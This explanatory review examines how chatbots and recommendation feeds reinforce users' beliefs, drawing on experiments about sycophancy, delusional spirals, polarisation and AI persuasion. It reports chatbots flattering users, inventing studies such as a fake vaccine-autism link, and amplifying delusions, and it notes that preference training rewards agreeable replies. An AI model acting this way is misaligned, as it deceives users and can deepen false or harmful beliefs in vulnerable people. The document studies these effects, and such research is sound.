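# How conversational AI reinforces users' beliefs, and whether user education prevents harm

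## What does it mean for a machine to reinforce a belief?

Belief reinforcement is an increase in the strength or certainty of a belief that a person already held or leaned toward. Scholars suspected the mass media of causing it long before computers ranked the news. In the 1960s the encyclopedia article *Communication, Mass* described television as probably too weak to upset deep-seated assumptions, yet able to strengthen viewers' existing leanings. Scholars later suspected social media feeds of the same effect, and now suspect conversational AI, the programs that answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, the best known of these chatbots, had a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Some people have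 become highly confident of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a man who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

Most cases are less dramatic. A parent might half suspect that a vaccine is unsafe and, if asked, would put the chance at one in five.

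### A feed, a message and a chatbot

A social media feed runs on a recommender system, software that picks and orders existing items for each user, usually by predicted engagement (the chance that the user will click, watch or reply). Suppose the parent lingers on a video about a child's allergic reaction. The software records the pause and ranks similar videos higher the next day. This can happen without her stating a view or anyone at the company having one about vaccines. If it continues, she may end up in an echo chamber, where people mostly encounter views like their own. How often feeds have this effect is disputed.

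Persuasion moves a person's belief toward a position chosen by the sender, often against the person's starting view. A health agency writes a leaflet to get every reader to vaccinate, and an anti-vaccine group writes one to get every reader not to. The second leaflet would also strengthen what this parent already suspected, so one message can persuade and reinforce at once. But the sender chooses which belief to promote when persuading, while a machine that merely reinforces strengthens whatever the user already believes. It would strengthen a trusting neighbour's confidence in the vaccine just as readily.

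A chatbot can persuade users of something new or reinforce what they already believe. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) instructed a chatbot to encourage parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, and gave it each parent's main reason for not having done so, so that it could tailor its persuasion. Without such an instruction, the view a chatbot supports depends in large part on what the user types. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, a user mentions doubts about the flu shot on a day when one headline reports no link between vaccines and autism and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would pick one of the two at random, while a sycophantic one would mention the allergic reaction or invent a study that found a link between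 vaccines and autism.

A feed could have made the same selection, but it could not have produced the invented study. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) draws the same distinction between search engines and social media, which filter existing content, and language models, which generate content on demand. The psychiatric review *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) orders these technologies by increasing personalisation, from static websites that show everyone the same text, through feeds, to chatbots that compose each reply for one person.

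The replies come from a language model, a program that engineers first train to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At this stage, the model can continue a text in any voice, helpful or not. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically train it on examples of good replies, then ask people to compare several replies to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its replies earn high predicted ratings. Engineers call this last stage reinforcement learning from human feedback. People often rate agreeable replies well, so the model learns to produce them even if no one asks for agreement.

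### More extreme, more certain, or deluded

The claim that a machine "strengthened" the parent's belief could mean at least three things, and people can easily cite a study that measures one of them as evidence of another.

Her attitude might become more extreme. Attitude extremity is how far a person's stated attitude is from the midpoint of the scale. If she rates how dangerous she thinks the vaccine is on a nine-point scale, where 5 is the midpoint, a move from 6 to 8 means her attitude has become more extreme.

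Or she might stay at 6 and become surer of it. Psychologists define attitude certainty, for instance in *Values and attitude certainty*, as the subjective sense that one's attitude is valid. They measure it with separate questions because it can change when the attitude itself does not. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) gave 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients the same three arguments against it. Half were told to expect the strongest arguments on that side, half the weakest. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer gave them a flattering score unrelated to what they had written. Some were led by this score to believe they had refuted the message very well. Within that group, students who thought they had beaten strong arguments averaged 7.0 out of 9 on certainty, against 6.1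 for those who thought they had beaten weak ones. Their attitudes toward drug testing did not differ reliably, so a survey that measured only attitudes would have missed the effect. The effect matters in practice, since a second experiment found a similar pattern in people's intentions to act on their attitude. Research on chatbots now often measures both outcomes, as in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

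A delusion is a fixed false belief, held with conviction despite contrary evidence and not shared by the person's culture. Certainty alone does not make a false belief a delusion. A parent who is sure that vaccines cause autism, and whose online forum has thousands of members who agree, is mistaken, but that alone would not lead a psychiatrist to call her deluded. A psychiatrist would be more likely to use the term for a man convinced that a nurse implanted a chip in his arm to read his thoughts. *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?* compares conspiracy beliefs with paranoid delusions and identifies two features of the delusions: the person is almost always the only target of the supposed plot, and is usually the only one who believes in it. Both kinds of belief can have the same content. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of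 Delusions in the Digital Age*, describe how stories about microchips in vaccines, which circulated widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, may also have supplied material for delusions in vulnerable people. A clinician therefore has to judge how the person holds the claim as well as what the claim is, and the boundary between delusions and other false beliefs is not sharp.

An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that began, grew or acquired its content during chatbot use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused the delusion. Augustin and colleagues use it more narrowly, for false beliefs that user and chatbot build up together over sustained interaction. They distinguish cases in which the chatbot worsened existing symptoms (an "amplifier") from cases in which symptoms appeared in a previously healthy person (a "catalyst"). The press prefers the term "AI psychosis". Tong, Gong and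 Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, treat their similar label, "AI-induced psychosis", as a working construct that nobody has yet validated as a clinical entity.

A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising as the chatbot responds. The term refers only to this rise in confidence, so someone can spiral to 99% certainty that a safe vaccine is dangerous without having a delusion in the psychiatric sense.

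### How far evidence should move her

There is a standard rule for how much a piece of evidence ought to change a belief, Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. The parent's one in five corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose that alarming reports make up three-fifths of all reports about a vaccine if it is unsafe and two-fifths if it is safe, the fractions Chandra and colleagues use in their simulated conversations. One alarming report then has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. It raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. This shift is modest and sensible, but five such reports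 in a row bring her to 65%, and ten to 94%.

If the vaccine is safe and the reports reach her unfiltered, ten of them will typically include about four alarming ones and six reassuring ones. Each reassuring report multiplies her odds by two-thirds, so she ends near 10%, less worried than when she started. The ratio of 1.5 is correct only for unfiltered reports. If a source passes on only the alarming ones, she would have received an alarming report today whether or not the vaccine was safe. The true likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and her odds should hardly move. She reached 94% by correct arithmetic from a wrong assumption about how the reports had reached her. Whether knowing this would help her is a harder question than it seems.

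Users may also do some of the selecting themselves through confirmation bias, the tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what they already believe. One part of this bias, which psychologists call positive testing, is looking for cases that would occur if a hunch were right. Batista and Griffiths illustrate it with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and must discover the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" proposes 8-10-12, is told that it fits, and grows more confident. The rule was simply "increasing numbers", which the player could have discovered only by trying a triple that broke their own hypothesis. People do the same online when they search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". Positive testing is close to the most efficient way to search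 when the thing sought is rare, but it can mislead when the search returns only matches. If a parent asks about vaccine dangers and a system supplies whatever fits the question, the result can be a lopsided sample of the evidence without anyone intending it.

### How to read the experiments

If heavy chatbot users held stranger beliefs than other people, that would not show that chatbots were responsible. The clinical paper *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* treats it as equally plausible that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes the condition worse. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups initially differ only by luck. Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 parents to receive no message, read government leaflets, or talk to one of two differently styled chatbots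 for at least three minutes. Dropout can still bias the comparison, because people who leave may differ from people who stay. About 90% of the no-message group supplied the main measurement, against 81% in each chatbot group, and the researchers had to estimate the missing answers statistically.

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert their results to a standardised effect size, written d (or g, a variant with a correction for small samples). It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.5, the figure is 64%. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) labels a d of 0.26 modest, 0.46 medium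 and 2.32 very large. The last value is the difference in how sycophantic people found two kinds of chatbot, not a difference in their beliefs. Two values of d are not always comparable, because studies can calculate the spread differently. Sehgal and colleagues used the spread that remained after accounting for each parent's initial intention, which gives a larger d than the raw spread would.

In their trial, the default chatbot raised the intention to vaccinate by a d of 0.48 compared with no message, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.65. In repeated studies, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The leaflets' estimated effect was slightly larger, at 0.53. After 45 days, neither chatbot showed any benefit over no message, and no group reported more vaccinations.

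The choice of comparison group matters even more for sycophancy. Parents who talk to an agreeing chatbot might finish at 6.5 on the nine-point scale, while parents who talk to a disagreeing one finish at 5.5. The agreeing chatbot may have pushed people up from 5.5, or it may have had no effect while the disagreeing one pulled them down from 6.5. We would need a group that had no chat to know which. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. This comparison isolates sycophancy well, but as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, it cannot show how using AI affects someone who would otherwise have decided alone.

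Their own experiment compared people who had no chat, people who used an ordinary chatbot and people who used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It measured whether people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together (convergence) or further apart (divergence). The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but it still produced convergence relative to no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence. Comparing only the two chatbot groups would have suggested that sycophancy drives people apart, and would have missed the convergence relative to no chat.

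A result that is not statistically significant is also easy to misread as evidence of no difference. By convention, a difference is significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. In their version of Wason's game, Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot show some participants sequences that confirmed their guess and others sequences that contradicted it. The rule was found by 8.4% of those who saw confirming sequences and 14.1% of those who saw contradicting ones, a difference that was not significant. But the confidence interval ran from 14.5 percentage points worse to 2.9 points better, so the result is compatible with either a serious harm or none. To argue that two groups are alike, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval fits inside a band of differences too small to matter. Batista and Griffiths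 ran one, as an exploratory analysis, on a different pair of groups, and concluded that the confirming chatbot was equivalent to an unmodified GPT-5.1, whose users found the rule 5.9% of the time.

Two questions about the parent and her chatbot remain. The first is whether chatbots amplify what people already believe, as many say feeds do, and by the same means. The second is whether knowing how chatbots work would protect her. User education covers any attempt to protect users by informing them, through labels, warnings, explanations, videos, courses or practice. It includes inoculation, in which people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they resist it later. A fair test would give the same chatbot to users with and without such education and then measure what they believe, since a parent may well recognise flattery and still be moved by it.

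## Do recommendation feeds push people toward more extreme views?

A feed could strengthen the parent's suspicion of vaccines only if it showed her more alarming videos than she would otherwise have seen, and those videos then changed what she believes. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly with politics rather than vaccines, and have found it much easier to change what people see than what they think.

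### From one click to the next

Early social networks showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It estimates how likely the user is to watch, like, reply to or share each post, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then records what the user does and uses that record to make the next estimates.

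In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would have seen in each feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

A loop can form once the software begins to show the parent more videos about allergic reactions. She now has more of them to linger on and less of everything else, so her behaviour seems to confirm the software's estimate of her interest. She might have watched a paediatrician's explanation for just as long, but the software rarely shows her one, so it collects little evidence of that interest. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, call this kind of feedback self-censoring.

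Other people's clicks matter too. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study how. Visitors saw ten articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one and could then like or share it. Each click made the article more popular, and popular articles moved up the list for later visitors. The site divided visitors into left, centre and right, and kept a separate popularity score for each group:

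gain in popularity = g × h

Here g is 1 if the visitor belongs to the group and 1 − λ if not. The setting λ controls personalisation. When λ is 0, all three groups get the same ranking, and when it is 1, each group's ranking depends only on its own members. The second factor, h, is 1 for a plain click and 1 + η for a click followed by a like or share, so η controls how much a like or share counts.

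The researchers first showed 432 people shuffled lists of articles to learn how they behave. An article one place higher drew about 9% more clicks, and people favoured articles that matched their own stance. Those with strong views liked or shared about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. These habits are enough to create a feedback loop. Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed as people clicked, with two settings either both at zero or raised to λ = 1 and η = 100. At the higher settings, left- and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrists' behaviour did not change significantly. Likes from the most partisan people had moved extreme articles up to where milder people on the same side would see them. Of the four topics, vaccination showed the largest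 shift toward extreme articles.

With η set to 100, one like counts as much as a hundred extra clicks, which is a very strong reward. The researchers also measured only clicks, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's opinion changed.

### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

In 2011, Eli Pariser introduced the filter-bubble hypothesis, which is that personalised ranking makes people more partisan by surrounding them with material like what they have already chosen. *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether ideological filtering causes polarisation.

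In 2018, Zeynep Tufekci made the stronger claim that YouTube's recommendations became more and more extreme. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts her examples: after videos of Donald Trump, YouTube suggested white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and after videos of Bernie Sanders, it suggested left-wing conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, call this pattern a rabbit hole to distinguish it from a filter bubble. The parent would be in a filter bubble if her feed kept showing her allergic reactions, and in a rabbit hole if it moved on to claims that doctors were hiding thousands of deaths.

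Like-minded material is common. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was about politics. These figures reflect users' choices of friends and groups as well as the algorithm's selections.

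To study YouTube's recommendations, researchers use simulated accounts, often called sock puppets, that follow recommendations by a fixed rule. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As the accounts followed successive recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts. The recommendations matched each account's politics from the start and became only slightly more extreme.

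However, a fixed rule is a poor imitation of how a person chooses videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) made a better comparison. Its simulated accounts first watched the videos that real people had watched, according to data from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, so that YouTube's software had a realistic history to work from. The researchers then compared what each person went on to watch with what an account would have watched by following only the recommendations. One of them, Manoel Ribeiro, wrote in a thread quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now. YouTube's recommendations also stopped reflecting an account's extremist history soon after the account switched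 to moderate videos. These viewers' own choices therefore did more than the recommendations to keep them watching extreme material.

How much TikTok keeps recommending a topic varies widely by topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 simulated accounts from the United States in September 2025 and January 2026. In one group, each account searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of a topic, then scrolled through TikTok's recommended feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that a language model judged to match its interests, and skipped the rest. The four accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines over the 15 days. Climate change videos almost vanished from the feeds too. Flat-earth videos increased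 at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days.

The result for US politics was the opposite. Political videos quickly rose to 60–80% of the feed and stayed there. Most came from the side the account had started on, but that side's share did not grow over time. Four other accounts that watched both sides equally received mostly videos against right-wing politics, which may reflect the news at the time.

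The audit offers only limited reassurance about vaccines. The simulated users also liked every cooking video they saw, so the software could recommend those harmless videos instead. A parent who responded only to vaccine videos might get a different feed. The researchers also recorded which side each video took but not how extreme it was, so the audit can detect a one-sided feed more easily than a shift toward more extreme videos.

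### Switching the algorithm off

Audits with simulated accounts cannot show what happens to anyone's beliefs. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments on that question. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their positions on issues and their hostility toward the other party did not change significantly. (Researchers call this hostility affective polarisation.)

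The content did not change as the filter-bubble hypothesis would predict. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that the share of Facebook content from like-minded sources fell only from 53.7% to 48.1%. The share from sources on the other side also fell, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Much of the one-sidedness evidently came from the accounts people followed and the groups they joined.

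Nyhan and colleagues therefore tested the effect of like-minded content directly. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. The experiment found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and was precise enough to rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations. A third experiment removed reshared posts and also found no detectable change in polarisation.

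Critics have raised several objections. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, told reporters that the experiment came too late because, by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiments, so the comparison group did not have the usual algorithm. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the project, considered the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

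The experiments were also short compared with the process they were meant to explain. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates that about six weeks of altered ranking changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1. An effect of 0.03 every six weeks would add up to 1.1 in under five years if none of it faded. Nobody knows whether it would accumulate this way. The institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much, but an experiment lasting a few weeks or months cannot settle the question.

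### Switching it on

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether switching a feed's algorithm on has an effect, even though switching it off does not. They recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the study, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

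Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
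| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Seven weeks of the ranked feed shifted views by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect on policy priorities alone was 0.11. The feed did not change party identification or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party), and the estimates for both were precise.

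People who switched the algorithm off showed no corresponding move back. Gauthier and colleagues' preferred explanation is that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm after they turn it off, and so keep seeing much of the same content. The ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This explanation is close to Haugen's complaint about the Facebook groups, and it would account for why Meta's experiments found so little.

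However, the two kinds of switch involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

X's algorithm may also not have reinforced what people already believed. Reinforcement should have moved Democrats left and Republicans right, but the opinions of Republicans and independents moved right while those of Democrats hardly moved. The algorithm had raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This looks like persuasion in one direction that worked mainly on people already open to it. However, the study was too small to compare the groups reliably, and it measured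 the tilt on only one platform during one summer.

### Hostile posts and slanted videos

A ranked feed and a chronological one differ in many ways, and the effects of some of these differences may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one feature of the feed. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, ran on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts showing at least four. Flagged posts made up about 10.6% of what people normally saw.

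After three days of normal feeds, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants. For others, it added more of them, chosen to match the participant's politics. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same. A week later, participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 points. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the national trend in partisan animosity. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts, but only while people were scrolling.

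Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 in the first case), so the true effects may be much smaller. Participants answered the final survey a day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence that the selection of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It is also consistent with the null result of Gauthier and colleagues, who compared X's whole ranked feed with a chronological one and did not isolate the most hostile posts.

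The evidence is weaker for video. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. Some were shown four suggestions, three of which took the same side as the last video, while others were shown two from each side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The slanted suggestions changed which videos people watched but had no substantial effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more so, and this also made little difference. The first video had some effect on people with moderate views, so the method could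 detect persuasion. But 23 minutes is a short time to radicalise anyone, and Liu, Hu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

### The few who seek out extreme material

An average can hide such a group. Suppose a feed moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and did not affect anyone else. The average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, far below the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. They found that the effect did not vary with how extreme users' politics were or how much like-minded content they had been seeing. But a comparison between broad groups can miss a few hundred people scattered among thousands.

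Most of what is known about viewers of extreme material comes from tracking what they watch. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, describes a study that recorded participants' viewing through a browser plug-in. In that study, 9.2% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 22.1% watched at least one from a looser network of "alternative" channels, which ranges from conservatives and libertarians to white nationalists. Related tracking research by Chen and colleagues linked such viewing to hostile sexism and found that viewers tended to subscribe to the channels. Other viewers arrive through links on other websites. Both patterns suggest that these viewers already wanted the material, although a recommendation may have introduced them to a channel before they subscribed.

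Some people also appear to move from milder channels to more extreme ones. An earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues covered 349 channels and found that people who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. YouTube recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder radical ones, but the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right, so a person following recommendations would have had to reach the milder radical channels first. Comments can't show whether the recommendations moved these people or they were already heading that way.

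Small percentages still matter on a platform as large as YouTube. Paul reports in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* that about 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly, and a tenth of one percent of them is 247,000 people. None of the experiments could have detected an effect confined to such a small share of users.

### Explaining the feed and handing over the controls

Most people cannot tell how a ranking algorithm affects them. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. People might choose differently if they could see how the feed worked.

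*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 102 American voters. Each participant rated 30 political news articles, one at a time, while a recommender learned from their ratings. Half also had a panel that showed what the system had inferred about them: how far left or right its top recommendations were on each of eleven topics, and how much of each topic it was recommending. They could adjust both with sliders.

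The panel made people more aware that their news was one-sided. It also changed what the system offered, but not in the same direction for everyone. The researchers scored extremeness from 0 (centrist) to 2. Among people whose recommendations started out most extreme, the score fell by 0.40 with the panel and barely changed without it. Among those whose recommendations started out least extreme, it rose by 0.15 with the panel and fell by 0.12 without it. Some people evidently used the sliders to get more partisan news than the system had been giving them.

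Political variety fell by about the same amount in both groups. A feed can be moderate without being varied, since one containing only centrist articles would score zero on both extremeness and diversity. People who moved their sliders to the centre often swapped one narrow selection for another. These results are tentative because each subgroup had only about 17 people, and none of the differences in extremeness between people with and without the panel passed the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests. The panel also combined an explanation with a set of controls, and the researchers did not test the explanation alone or measure whether anyone's political views changed.

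The most common control platforms offer is a chronological feed, and the X experiment shows its limits. A user who switches to it still sees posts from accounts they followed while using the algorithmic feed. To undo the algorithm's influence, they would also have to unfollow people they have come to like.

Messages inside the feed have a further problem, because the software learns from how people respond to them. Luo and colleagues studied a short-video platform that boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. A randomly chosen group was shown these videos between 1 and 5 a.m., and late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%. The researchers think the reminders showed that people liked celebrity videos more than the ranking software had estimated. The software then recommended more of them, and people in the group were still using the app more than others several weeks after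 the reminders stopped.

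## How do persuasive messages change minds, and does forewarning blunt them?

Changing what people saw in their feeds had little effect on their opinions in most of the experiments. People who write persuasive messages can devote the whole message to arguing for one conclusion, but the effect is usually small too. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 political advertisements to about 34,000 people across 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed the share of people intending to vote for a candidate by 0.7 percentage points.

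### How much targeting adds

Campaigns have long hoped to be more persuasive by sending different messages to different people. A health agency could write about side effects to parents who suspect a vaccine is unsafe, and about recent outbreaks to parents who think the disease has disappeared. Using detailed personal data to do this is called microtargeting. Public alarm about it peaked in 2018, with the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users.

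Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements had much the same effect on different kinds of people, which leaves little to gain from targeting. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used machine learning to predict which message would work best on whom. In their first study, the targeted messages had about 70% more effect than the alternatives, but mainly on one of the two issues. Targeting by several characteristics worked no better than targeting by one.

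Language models make it easy to write a separate message for every reader, but personalising messages has so far made them little more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages from a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave some chatbots each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others to use details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no version of it added more than one point. However, the chatbots without this information still responded to what each user typed, so the study measured only the effect of personalising them further.

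An appeal to values that people don't share may even strengthen the view it was meant to change. In Wise, Zhou and colleagues' *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 Americans discussed the defence budget with a neutral chatbot or one that framed the same facts to favour cuts or increases. On average, preferences shifted in the direction of the framing. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and over half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, became firmer in their original view. The evidence is weak because more than a third of the 514 people recruited did not complete the study, and large studies of factual corrections have rarely found this effect.

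### What persuasive chatbots achieve

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position. Some people read a 200-word message by the same model instead. Talking to GPT-4o had 41% more effect than reading its message, and a month later between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. (Conversation does not always win: in the HPV vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues, government leaflets did about as well as a chatbot.)

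Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, so the developers' later training mattered more than a large increase in size.

In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris (Bailey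 and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

The effects were larger elsewhere. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, The Star reported in *Studies* (2025). The largest shift came in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because few of them had firm views on it. Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, since a person can move three points on a preference scale and still vote the same way. The researchers had also paid participants to talk about politics, so the chatbots had their attention.

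### Many claims, some of them false

The leading explanation for these effects is that chatbots make many specific factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to moral values, and facts and evidence. Chatbots told to use facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Those told to appeal to moral values moved opinions less than either. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion.

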